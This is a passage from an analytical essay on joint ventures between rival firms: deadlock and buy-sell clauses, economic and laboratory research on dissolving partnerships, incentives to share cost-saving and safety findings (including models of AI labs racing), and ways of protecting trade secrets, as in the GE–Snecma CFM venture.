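|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knows B's valuation and names the price | 41 | B sells | +9 | +1 |
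| B knows A's valuation and names the price | 49 | A buys | +1 | +9 |
| A does not know B's valuation and names its own | 50 | B sells | 0 | +10 |
| B does not know A's valuation and names its own | 40 | A buys | +10 | 0 |
| A names the price and B cannot raise money | 25 | B has to sell | +25 | −15 |

A ends up with the venture in every case. The price determines who gets the gain of 10 from moving the venture to the parent that values it more. A parent that knows the other's valuation can take nearly all of this gain by naming the price. One that doesn't can protect itself by naming its own valuation, but the other parent then gets the whole gain.

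It could take a chance instead. Let v be the value that the naming parent places on a half share, p the price, and q the probability that the other parent sells. If the other sells, the naming parent gains v − p. If the other buys, it gains p − v. Its expected gain is therefore:

q(v − p) + (1 − q)(p − v) = (2q − 1)(v − p)

A parent profits on average from naming a price below its own valuation only if the other parent is more likely to sell than to buy. If A values the stake at 50 and names 41, and there is a 30% chance that B will sell, A loses 3.6 on average. B avoids this risk because it sees the price before choosing whether to buy or sell. A poorly informed parent therefore prefers to wait for the other to name a price.

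A parent is at a similar disadvantage when the other knows more about the business itself. Suppose a half share is worth either 30 or 50 to both parents, and only the one that runs the factory knows which. If the other names a price of 40, the informed parent sells when the share is worth 30 and buys when it is worth 50. The uninformed parent loses 10 either way.

In the last row of the table, B wants to buy at 25 but cannot raise the money, so it has to sell for 15 less than its share is worth to it. Lawyers commonly warn about this risk, and Gardot's main remedy is to give the buyer a reasonable time to arrange finance.

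A low offer can still backfire on the richer parent. The majority owner of a French company, Business Value Challenge, had an offer for its shares from the catering group Sodexo. It used a buy-sell agreement to offer a minority owner 40% less than Sodexo's price, expecting to resell at a profit. The minority owner instead bought the majority owner's shares and sold the whole company to someone else. In 2011, France's highest court upheld the agreement.

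Rivalry complicates the calculation, because a parent that sells must then compete with a venture its rival fully owns. If this competition would cost B's other business 15, B gets p − 15 by selling at price p. If it buys at that price, it gets the whole venture, worth 80, minus p. B then prefers to sell only if the price is above 47.5, compared with 40 without the loss to its other business. A parent may therefore try hard to keep a venture it does not particularly want.

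### Theory and laboratory evidence

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) examines whether owners who know only their own valuations can pass a business to whichever of them values it most, without outside money and without any owner expecting to do worse than by keeping its share. It proves that this is always possible when the shares are equal and never possible when one owner holds everything. A sole owner can only sell, so it has a reason to exaggerate what the business is worth. An owner with an equal share might end up buying or selling, so exaggerating could work against it.

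If two owners' valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, an efficient outcome is possible as long as the larger share is no more than about 79%. This condition holds for 58% of the possible ways to divide the shares. An efficient outcome is possible for 93% of divisions with four owners and 99% with six.

Cramton and colleagues also designed an auction that achieves the efficient outcome. In the simplest case, two equal owners submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the business and pays the other the difference between the bids. Each owner gains on average, but if the bids are nearly equal, the loser gives up half a business for almost nothing, a risk few parents would accept in a contract.

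The buy-sell clause is simpler but less efficient, as McAfee showed in *Amicable divorce* (1992). An owner that does not know the other's valuation will name a price between its own valuation and the middle of the likely range. Suppose a half share could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to each owner. The best price is halfway between the naming owner's valuation and 50, so an owner that values a half share at 80 names 65. If the other owner values it at 70, that owner will buy, even though the first owner values the business more.

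Van Essen and Wooders (2024), in *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose*, calculated that mistakes of this kind lose 6.25% of the possible gain from ending joint ownership when valuations are spread evenly in this way. The rule is simple enough to justify this small loss. Waiting may cause a greater loss, since each owner wants the other to name the price. Van Essen and Wooders cite a laboratory experiment in which people accepted significant waiting costs to avoid going first. To solve this, Van Essen and Wooders suggest that both owners name a price before a random draw decides whose price will apply. In their model, this always gives the business to the owner that values it more.

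Owners can also bid for the right to choose, as de Frutos and Kittsteiner proposed in *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (2006). The bids rise until one owner drops out. That owner receives the amount reached and must name the price. Owners with very high or very low valuations have the most to gain from choosing, so the one nearer the middle drops out first. In the example above, the owner with a valuation of 70 would name a price below 70, and the owner with a valuation of 80 would buy.

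Something similar seems to have happened at Cable London, which Comcast UK and Telewest owned equally. In 1998, after Comcast announced it would sell its British cable interests to NTL, the two owners agreed that Comcast or NTL would name the price. Telewest bought the other half in August 1999 at the named price of about £428 million. Telewest also agreed to buy another cable company, Birmingham Cable, for £125 million. De Frutos and Kittsteiner believe that the payments included a price for the right to choose.

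These models assume that the owners will use the clause, but most contracts make it optional. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, studied owners who could also make an ordinary offer to buy or sell, which the other could refuse. Suppose that a deadlocked business is worth nothing but would be worth $2 to a single owner. The best price an owner could name under the buy-sell clause gives each of them $1. An ordinary offer of one cent for the other's half would bring the first owner almost $2, because the other's only alternative is nothing. The model allows only one offer, and a counter-offer would weaken this advantage.

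In a test of the theory, 116 students at the University of Alberta played 16 paid rounds in changing pairs. Each pair jointly owned a business worth 150 in three cases out of four and 400 in the rest. The business would be worth 100 more under a single owner. One player in each pair could make one offer of any type.

When both players knew the value of the business, more than 90% of offers were ordinary ones. The share was 84% when only the player receiving the offer knew it, and 62% to 72% when only the player making the offer did. Many ordinary offers failed. When both players knew the value, they stayed in joint ownership in 15% of cases and so lost the extra 100. When an uninformed player made the offer for a business worth 400, 51% of offers failed. Uninformed players most often offered 105 for the other half, which informed players whose half was worth 200 always refused.

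In a smaller experiment with 36 students, Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, allowed only buy-sell offers. In one version, the informed player had to name the price. In the other, both players decided at the same time whether to name one. In this second version, uninformed players declined to name a price in 63% of cases and informed players in 33%, and the deadlock continued in the 24% of cases where neither named one. When a sale took place, the players split the value equally 10% of the time, compared with 28% when the informed player had to name the price. Each version ran in a single session, so part of the difference may come from the particular groups of students.

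Both experiments suggest that a contract should require the better-informed parent to name the price. A Canadian judge described the same approach in a 2010 case, and Landeo and Spier (2013) argue in a separate article that courts should use buy-sell offers more widely to resolve deadlocks. However, parents often cannot tell when they sign which of them will later know more.

### How often parents use these clauses

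Only 27% of Ankura's 50-50 agreements allowed a parent to leave or end the venture because of a deadlock. The figure was 28% for ventures with two unequal parents and 9% for those with more than two. Thirty agreements is a small sample, but deadlock clauses were about as rare in Velez-Calle's much larger sample.

Buy-sell clauses are much more common among property companies. All 33 firms that answered a survey by their American trade association, NAREIT, had them in their agreements, but 82% said they rarely or never used them. Brooks and colleagues point out that the survey does not show whether deadlocks were rare or whether the owners found other ways to part. Mason Hayes & Curran also report that parent companies rarely use the clauses they negotiate.

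Buy-outs are common. According to a study by Hauswald and Hege that de Frutos and Kittsteiner cite, 32% of 193 American ventures with two parents ended in a buy-out between 1985 and 2000, and another 20% ended in liquidation or a sale to an outsider. The parents probably negotiated many of these buy-outs without a buy-sell clause, which would fit the laboratory results, but the study does not show how they reached agreement.

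Two rival brewers, Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle, jointly owned Baltic Beverages Holding, the largest brewer in Russia, under an agreement with a buy-sell clause. Carlsberg wanted full control, but instead of naming a price for the venture, it joined with Heineken in 2007 to bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. Scottish & Newcastle started arbitration, claiming that this broke the agreement, and one of its managers accused Carlsberg of trying to get the venture "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle accepted the takeover in April 2008, after months of costly negotiations. The clause could not stop a richer rival from buying the parent company along with its share of the venture.

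### Winding up and the threat of a harsh clause

The last remedy is to wind up the venture, which the contract may let either parent demand after everything else has failed. A liquidator then sells the assets and divides what is left. This can be slow and expensive, and it may create a tax bill. A venture that relies on its parents may also be worth little without them. Gardot notes that when a parent leaves, the venture can lose that parent's patent licences, staff, buildings and financial guarantees. Such losses also reduce the value of a buy-out. If the venture can operate without its parents, selling all of it to an outsider may bring a better price.

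Because these outcomes are so unpleasant, some lawyers think that a harsh clause can work without anyone using it. Mason Hayes & Curran suggest that the parents may even do best to leave out compulsory buy-outs, since the prospect of an endless deadlock forces them to compromise. Scherer describes a clause designed to discourage the parents from triggering it. Once one parent does, an independent expert values the shares, and the other parent may either buy the triggering parent's shares at 80% of the valuation or sell its own at 120%. If the expert values a half share at 45, the triggering parent must either sell at 36 or buy at 54, losing 9 either way.

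It is plausible that the threat of these clauses makes parents settle, but the fact that parents rarely use the clauses does not prove it. In a survey, parents who settled because of the threat look the same as parents who are stuck and afraid to use a clause first. In the laboratory, a buy-sell option did not prevent deadlocks. The lack of an agreed exit did not make the Airbus parents settle quickly either.

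A harsh clause also puts more pressure on the parent with more to lose. If closing the venture would cost A 5 and B 30, B has reason to give up almost anything worth less than 30 to prevent it. The threat then ends the deadlock in favour of A, whether or not A's plan is better. A harsh clause is therefore safest as a last resort between parents of similar strength, with milder remedies for ordinary disputes such as the annual budget.

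### Ventures with nothing to buy

A buy-sell clause is useless if the venture owns nothing that a parent would want to buy. Members of a research consortium usually have no shares to sell, and their most valuable equipment and staff belong to their own companies. Scherer considers contract-based ventures suitable for research partly because members can end them easily. In such a venture, a dissatisfied member's only real threat is to leave, as some members of Sematech did.

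The strength of a threat to leave depends on what the other members would lose. If ten members each pay 10 a year towards a research budget of 100 and one leaves, the other nine can replace its money by paying about 11 each, so they have little reason to give in. If four leave together, the remaining six would have to pay almost 17 each, and some of them may leave as well. A single member has more power if it contributes something that money cannot easily replace, such as a unique laboratory.

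A member that leaves a research body loses access to future results. Leaving a body that sets common safety rules may instead be an advantage, because the member no longer has to follow the rules while its rivals still do, and the member that cares least about the rules can make the strongest threat to leave. The body can discourage leaving with long notice periods or by ending a departing member's right to use shared work, but if these terms are too harsh, firms may refuse to join.

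Members can still use remedies that do not depend on shares. The chair can rotate, and an independent director can break ties. An outside expert can decide whether a product has passed an agreed test, though the members still have to agree how much risk is acceptable. Majority voting is also easier to accept than in a company like Airbus, because a member that loses an important vote can leave without selling a factory.

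## When it pays a rival to share what it knows

Parents can use voting rules and exit clauses to settle disputes, but these don't give any parent a reason to share its best knowledge. A parent gains from sharing a finding only if what it gets in return is worth more than the advantage the finding gives a competitor. That depends heavily on what the finding does.

### Findings that cut costs

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell. Each firm chooses its output while taking the other's as given. If their unit costs are c1 and c2, firm 1 sells

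q1 = (100 − 2c1 + c2)/3

and its profit is the square of that quantity. At a unit cost of 40, each firm sells 20 and earns 400. Firm 1 then finds a way to cut the cost to 30.

| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Combined profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 400 | 400 | 800 | 60.0 |
| Firm 1 keeps the finding | 711 | 278 | 989 | 56.7 |
| Firm 1 shares the finding | 544 | 544 | 1,089 | 53.3 |

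Sharing raises the combined profit by 100 and lowers the price, but firm 1 loses 167 and firm 2 gains 267. Firm 1 will therefore share only if firm 2 compensates it. Any fixed payment between 167 and 267 leaves both better off.

Firm 2 can also offer a finding of its own instead of money. If that finding saves another 10 per unit, each firm earns 544 when both keep their findings to themselves. If they swap, both have a unit cost of 20 and earn 711, so neither needs to pay the other.

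The gain from sharing also depends on how much the finding cuts the unit cost. If the cut is d, sharing raises combined profit by d(40 − d)/3. This gain is largest, at 133, when d is 20, and falls to zero when d is 40, which brings the unit cost to zero. A firm with a very large breakthrough gains so much from keeping it to itself that its rival can barely pay enough to make sharing worthwhile.

### Findings that prevent accidents

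Now suppose that firm 1's finding has no effect on costs but cuts a firm's risk of an accident from 10% to 2%. An accident at either firm costs both of them 200, perhaps because customers stop trusting the product or a regulator halts all sales. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is:

- 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8% if firm 1 keeps the finding
- 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 4.0% if it shares the finding.

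Sharing saves each firm about 16 on average (7.8% of 200) without any payment. Firm 1 may still share too little, because it counts only its own saving. If documenting the method for firm 2 cost 20, firm 1 would not do it, although the two firms together would save 31 and the public might save more.

The result depends on a rival's accident hurting firm 1's business. If an accident at firm 2 instead sent firm 1 customers worth 100, firm 1 would lose about 8 on average by sharing.

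The calculation also assumes that firms do not respond to a safer method by taking more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs that do. In its example, safety research that is 25% more productive would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. The starting figure of 75% is an assumption, so the example shows how working faster can offset a safety gain but is weak evidence of how large the offset is.

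### Findings that do both

Many findings both lower costs and prevent accidents. For example, a better way to control a chemical process may waste less material and cause fewer explosions. If firm 1's finding cuts the unit cost from 40 to 30 and the accident risk from 10% to 2%, sharing it reduces firm 1's profit by 167 and saves the firm only 16.

Firm 1 would share this finding for free only if an accident cost it more than about 2,100 (three times its profit of 711) or if the finding saved less than about 1.1 per unit. Firm 1 could still sell the finding, since it would accept anything above 151 and firm 2 would pay up to 283. If it doesn't sell, it does best by separating out the safety part and sharing only that.

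However, even a pure safety warning can help a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies an AI lab that can publish proof of a danger without revealing anything else about its work. Outsiders use the warning to prevent accidents. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that the lab has made progress and speed up its own research. Labs with a lead lose the most from this, so they keep quiet more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of less advanced labs, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

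Ding proves that voluntary warnings still make accidents less likely if the lab's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of accidents. The lab would stay silent if it expected the rival's haste to do more harm than the warning prevented. With large payments for reporting, a lab may publish a warning even if doing so increases the risk. A confidential channel to the people who can act on the danger works better. Adding one to the same example reduces the rival's response to public warnings from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

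### Spillovers and joint research budgets

Firms cannot keep everything they learn to themselves. The standard model of research between rivals, from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, therefore takes a fixed rate of spillover as given. Two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. If firm 1's research saves it x1 per unit and firm 2's saves it x2, firm 1's unit cost is

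A − x1 − βx2

where A is the starting cost and β is the share of the rival's saving that it gets free. Each further saving costs more than the last.

Firm 1's research lowers firm 2's cost through the spillover, but it also makes firm 1 a stronger competitor. Firm 2's output changes in proportion to (2β − 1)x1, so the research harms firm 2 when β is below one-half and helps it when β is above one-half.

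A firm that sets its own budget ignores both effects. When the two firms set their budgets together to maximise their combined profit, they account for both. They then do less research than they would separately if β is below one-half, and more if it is above.

With the demand and starting cost used earlier and a research cost of 1.5x², a joint budget at a β of 0.2 reduces each firm's own saving from 9.5 to 6.0 and raises the price from 52.4 to 55.2. At a β of 0.8, it increases the saving from 6.3 to 10.5 and lowers the price from 52.4 to 47.4. If the firms also agreed on how much to sell at that β, they would do more research, raising the saving to 12.3, but the price would rise to 58.9.

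The original article contains a reversed inequality, so it ranks the outcomes for small spillovers wrongly. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin later corrected this in an erratum. When spillovers are small, firms that don't cooperate at all do the most research and sell the most.

Partners in a research venture can also raise the spillover by agreeing to share all their results. According to Kamien and Zang's *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (1993), Kamien, Muller and Zang showed in 1992 that prices are lowest and profits highest when all firms in an industry both share their results and set their research budgets together. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas give the same ranking for the example above if β is 0.2 without an agreement and 1 with full sharing.

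| Arrangement | Each firm's own saving | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 9.5 | 52.4 | 431 |
| Joint budget only | 6.0 | 55.2 | 448 |
| Sharing only | 5.2 | 53.0 | 510 |
| Sharing and a joint budget | 12.6 | 43.2 | 568 |

Sharing without a joint budget is profitable, but it almost halves the research each firm does, because each can rely on the other's. This favours a venture that runs a common research programme over an agreement that only requires members to exchange reports. The venture need not include the whole industry, since Kamien and Zang show that splitting an industry into two competing ventures sometimes leads to lower prices.

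These models do not establish whether spillovers in a given industry are above or below one-half. Economists have looked for evidence in the research spending of firms in consortia, including Sematech.

### Getting partners to disclose honestly

An agreement to share everything is hard to enforce, because partners cannot easily tell what a firm has withheld. The founders of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American research consortium formed in 1982, were at first reluctant to send it their best researchers. *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, 1991) cites this example and looks for payment rules that would overcome such reluctance.

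In their model, firms first disclose as much of their knowledge as they choose. Each then works alone on the same innovation, which is worth V, and finally they compete on price. Partners can check what a firm discloses, so it can hide knowledge but cannot claim more than it has. The rules therefore reward the firm that discloses the most, called the leader:

1. The leader may use any innovation it develops without paying a fee.
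2. If exactly one other firm succeeds, that firm may use its innovation but pays the leader a fixed fraction of V.
3. If several other firms succeed, one of them, chosen at random, may use its innovation and pays the leader the whole of V.

A firm pays only if it earns at least V in the market. A successful leader therefore has a reason to stay out of the market, since competing on price would destroy the profit that funds its fee.

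A fee high enough to make the leader disclose also takes away much of the other firms' reward for success. They then do too little research, and the leader may do too much. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose an entry fee, which the other firms pay the leader before they start their research. Because this fee doesn't depend on the results, it doesn't weaken their incentive to succeed. If the leader can also limit how many firms enter, suitable fees always produce full disclosure and the ideal amount of research. Without entry fees, this is possible only in some cases, for example when success is likely enough or there are enough competitors.

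These rules would be hard to apply in real ventures. An impartial overseer has to certify who disclosed the most, and competition authorities may object to rivals charging one another to enter a race. The model also assumes the leader already knows everything the others know. In many ventures, each partner knows something the others don't, and no firm is clearly the leader.

In another approach, the fee depends on how much knowledge a firm discloses. In *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge*, d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet apply this to two firms racing for a patent. They find that the firm that is behind can obtain full disclosure even though it doesn't know in advance how much the other knows.

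### When knowing a rival's progress increases the risk

Partners that share their methods also learn how far ahead or behind they are, and this can make them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

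A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
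|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is therefore usually more dangerous than private knowledge when capability varies widely. It can be safer when capability varies little and enmity is low, as in the third row.

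### What this result depends on

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a close race makes even a small cut in safety worthwhile. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a lead only improves the chance of winning. If two competitors score k1 and k2, the odds in favour of the first are e^(m(k1 − k2)) to 1, where e is about 2.718 and m measures how decisive a lead is.

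For the plotted values, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that level, a competitor that halves its safety from 1 to 0.5 beats an otherwise equal rival 95% of the time. When luck plays a larger part, a competitor gains less by cutting safety, and public knowledge is safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed that America was far behind. America built quickly, and in 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They suggest that credible information might have prevented the race, but they chose their historical cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

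They also expect a competitor that knows it is far behind to give up and develop safely. The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions.

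In the early models, each competitor chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and stop racing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because each can rely on the other to follow. If they find out slowly, they may race until there is a disaster.

Faster detection is not always better, though. It can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first when the firm is only moderately confident that the rival is willing to stop. In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, but each sees the other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the informal truce build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

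Sharing the knowledge itself would change the race more than sharing news about it. In Gan's model, three competing AI labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period of development. If all of them immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The period would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

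Gan notes that real publication falls short of this, because labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also benefit. The model also covers what labs do once they all publish, but a lab that is ahead has the same reason as firm 1 in the cost example to keep its findings private.

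## How partners share work while keeping trade secrets

A firm that wants to keep its best findings private may still need a rival's help to build a product. Because working together spreads knowledge between the parent firms, they try to organise the joint work so that each sees little more than the task requires.

### How secrets leak

Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, list five kinds of information that a partner in joint research can pick up:

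- hints about the other firm's strategy, the direction of its research and which ideas are feasible
- figures against which to compare its own performance
- the identity of key people, whom it may later hire
- written knowledge, such as formulas, designs and procedures
- tacit knowledge, meaning skills and routines that nobody has written down.

Some scholars argue that firms can hardly avoid giving away hints, comparisons and names. Contracts can limit the use of written knowledge, and researchers can often divide a project so that they share little tacit knowledge. Joint manufacturing and marketing expose much more of it, because people have to see each other's routines to work together efficiently.

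Knowledge passes between the parents most directly through seconded staff, the employees each parent lends to the venture. They learn how the other parent's engineers solve problems and use that experience when they return to their own firm. Design reviews also reveal knowledge, since engineers have to explain which versions of a part failed, and a rival that knows this can avoid trying them. Suppliers can also carry knowledge between firms. A toolmaker that improves a machine for one parent may sell the improved model to the other.

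Even the prices a parent charges the venture can reveal its costs. Suppose a parent sells the venture a component for 100, then for 80 once total output has doubled, and for 64 after it has doubled again. If the price follows the cost, the other parent can work out that the cost falls by a fifth with each doubling and estimate what its rival could charge for similar products elsewhere. The Airbus parents had this kind of reason to keep their accounts private.

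Much of this information is harmless on its own but useful when combined, so what a partner knows depends on how long it has watched and how well it understands what it sees. *Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014) reports that firms learn more from partners whose technology overlaps with their own. Learning also rises with the length of an alliance up to a point, then falls. Rivals often have similar technology, so they are well placed to use leaked information.

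### Learning races

Some firms learn much faster than their partners. Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, analysed nine alliances and traced the difference to whether a firm sets out to learn, how open its partner is, and how well its own staff can absorb new skills. A firm that has acquired its partner's skill needs the partner less and can demand better terms or leave, so Hamel doubted that how long an alliance lasts is a good measure of its success. The way people worked together seemed to matter more than the legal structure. The nine cases show how this happens, but they are too few to show how often it does.

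*The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) distinguishes between common benefits, which come from the joint work, and private benefits, which a firm gets by using its partner's skills in its own business outside the alliance. Competition inside the alliance is most severe when private benefits are large compared with common ones. This is more likely when the alliance covers only a small part of a firm's business, because the firm then has many other markets in which to use what it learns.

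Profitable joint work can protect the partner that learns more slowly. Suppose firms A and B each spend 10 a year on an alliance and earn 6 a year from its products. Each also hopes to learn a skill worth 30 to its own business, which takes A two years and B four. After two years, A has lost 8 on the joint work but gained the skill, so it is 22 ahead. Staying would cost it another 4 a year, so it leaves. B has also lost 8 and has only half-learned its skill. If the joint products had earned each firm 12 a year, A would have stayed and B would have had time to finish learning.

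A firm that expects a race may hide more, since an open partner invites exploitation, as *The interorganizational learning dilemma* (1998) points out. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objects that Khanna and colleagues use simple economic models somewhat remote from how managers run alliances. The example above has this weakness, since a real B would probably notice A's progress and react before the two years were up.

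### Narrowing and dividing the work

Protections make a parent more willing to share, but they also make joint work harder. Suppose a finding would add 12 to a venture's profit, which two parents share equally, but would cost the parent that owns it 8 if the rival also used it in its own products. If the owner expects the rival to do so, it would gain 6 and lose 8, so it withholds the finding. A protection that halves the chance of such use cuts the expected loss to 4, and the owner then shares. But if the protection also costs the venture 5 in delays, the owner's gain falls to 3.5 and it withholds the finding again. In this example, the protection is useful only if it costs the venture less than 4.

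The simplest way to protect trade secrets is to narrow the venture's scope. The parents might do research together but manufacture and sell separately, so that neither sees the other's factories or customers. This can slow development and reduce quality. Oxley and Sampson cite research on product development, including work on electronics, in which firms did better when designers, factory engineers and marketing staff worked at the same time and exchanged information in small batches. If a venture stops at research, its designers may hear about production problems late or not at all.

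Parents can also divide the product at an interface. They agree on how two parts will fit together, including their dimensions, loads and temperatures, and each designs its own part in private. The partner knows what the part must do but not how it does it. However, this makes improvements that affect both parts hard to find. A change that would cost one side $1 and save the other $3 may never happen, because neither knows both figures. When the assembled product fails, each side has only part of the evidence about why.

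### Contracts, barriers and rules for staff

Contracts usually separate the knowledge each parent brings in ("background") from the knowledge the project creates ("foreground"). Each parent keeps its background and licenses it for the project only. Foreground may belong to the venture, to the parent whose staff created it or to both parents, with licences that restrict each parent to certain products or markets.

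The boundary between the knowledge a parent brings (its background) and the knowledge the venture creates causes disputes when the venture improves one parent's process, because the improvement may be useless without the original process. Giving the original owner all rights to improvements settles who owns them, but the other parent then has less reason to work on them. Each parent also has to list its background before work begins, and a detailed list reveals to a rival what that parent knows.

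A firewall inside a parent company bars staff who work on the venture from joining the parent's competing project or opening its records. This is a drawback for a firm with only one leading expert in a field, because that person can work on only one of the two projects.

A clean team is a small group, often of outside consultants, that examines both parents' data and reports only its conclusion. It is useful when the parents need an answer that depends on both firms' secrets, such as whose factory could make a part more cheaply. Some industries use a permanent neutral third party for this. Competition law may require this separation when the data include prices or plans. The parents have to act on the conclusion without being able to check the details behind it.

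When seconded staff return, their employer can make them hand back documents and keep them off competing projects for an agreed period, but it cannot make them forget what they learned. Some contracts accept this through a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without notes. The clause favours the parent whose people learn faster. Long bans on competing projects may also deter the best engineers from joining a venture, because the bans would hold up their careers afterwards.

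Parents can also disclose knowledge in tiers. Everyone on the project might see test results, named engineers might see designs, and manufacturing know-how might stay with its owner unless the project cannot continue without it. A parent can open further tiers as its partner invests more. But whoever approves requests will usually get more blame for a leak than for a delay, so too much tends to end up in the most restricted tier.

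### CFM International

CFM International, an equal joint venture between the American company General Electric (GE) and the French engine maker Snecma, combined several of these protections. Its first engine, the CFM56, later powered the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. Snecma's managers proposed a joint engine to GE in April 1970, according to GE's own account of the venture, *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy, 2019). The two companies already knew each other because Snecma made parts for a larger GE engine.

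GE planned to contribute the core, the high-pressure centre of the engine where the fuel burns. The core came from an engine GE was developing for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber. In 1972 the White House refused an export licence. George Shultz, the treasury secretary, objected that American taxpayers had paid for the technology and that France would receive it years before the bomber entered service. The Defense Department also worried that the technology might reach the Russians, according to FlightGlobal. GE was ready to send the core abroad, so the pressure for secrecy came mainly from the US government.

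In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs*, written for President Nixon in 1973, Flanigan writes that developing the engine would cost about $350 million and that neither GE nor its American rival Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to pay for such an engine alone. He adds that a refusal might encourage the Europeans to form their own engine consortium. The government had already spent about $100 million on the part of the core that the joint engine would use.

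As a compromise, GE offered to delay exporting the core until late 1974, take charge of fitting the engine together and carry out the most sensitive tests in the United States. It would also pay the government $20,000 per engine, or about $80 million if the venture sold 4,000. The Defense Department wanted about $100 million, half of it before any sales, and preferred to refuse the licence. Nixon approved the licence in 1973, on condition that France sign an agreement protecting the technology and promise not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

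In the early years, GE built the cores in the United States and shipped them to Snecma's plant in France, where they went into a locked room that even Snecma's president could not enter. Snecma's workers delivered their parts to the room, and GE's employees attached them to the cores before the engines left the room for finishing. GE therefore had to keep its own staff at the plant to do work that Snecma's workers might otherwise have done.

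GE and Snecma divided the CFM56 engine in a way that let them share the work while keeping trade secrets. GE supplied the core, made up of the high-pressure compressor, the combustor and the high-pressure turbine, while Snecma supplied the fan and the low-pressure compressor and turbine. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, an engineering paper from the programme's early years, treats defining and controlling the interface as a separate management task, alongside security. Snecma's designers had to know the pressure, temperature and flow of the gas leaving the core, but not how GE shaped and cooled the blades inside it.

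Each parent still owns the technology in its own part of the engine, according to sponsored content on FlightGlobal. The venture has almost no staff or assets, so it holds few secrets of its own. The parents agree on customer contracts and split the revenue equally, but they do not tell each other their costs or supplier terms.

This rule avoids the main quarrel at Airbus because the parents do not have to agree on a price for each part. As under Airbus's fixed prices, each parent keeps whatever it saves. Olivier Savin, a senior CFM executive, told FlightGlobal that this drives both parents to cut costs.

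Equal revenue shares have weaknesses too. If an engine sells for 100 and the parents' costs are 45 and 35, they earn 5 and 15. They can correct the imbalance only by moving work or changing the split, and they must do so without seeing each other's accounts. Equal shares can also discourage investment. A parent that spends 6 on an improvement that raises revenue by 10 receives only 5 of the increase, so it will refuse unless its partner makes a matching effort, even though the two would gain 4 together.

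The parents also limited the venture's scope. CFM sells every engine that either parent makes with between 18,000 and 50,000 pounds of thrust. Outside that range, each parent may use the technology it developed for CFM in its own products.

This boundary caused trouble in the mid-1990s, when Airbus planned a longer A340 that needed more thrust than the agreement covered. In April 1996, Airbus signed an exclusive agreement with GE to study the engine. Moxon reported that Snecma might still join, but that GE had rejected French leadership. Snecma had by then built its own demonstration core, and its president, Bernard Dufour, told FlightGlobal that he wanted part of the core in the next joint engine.

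Dufour also negotiated with Pratt & Whitney Canada over a regional jet engine. Moxon reported that Snecma would have made the core under the original plan, and that the project put Snecma in conflict with GE. The interface had kept Snecma from getting access to GE's core, but Snecma still wanted to make one. Flight International's Sedbon judged that Dufour's drive to strengthen the company had largely backfired.

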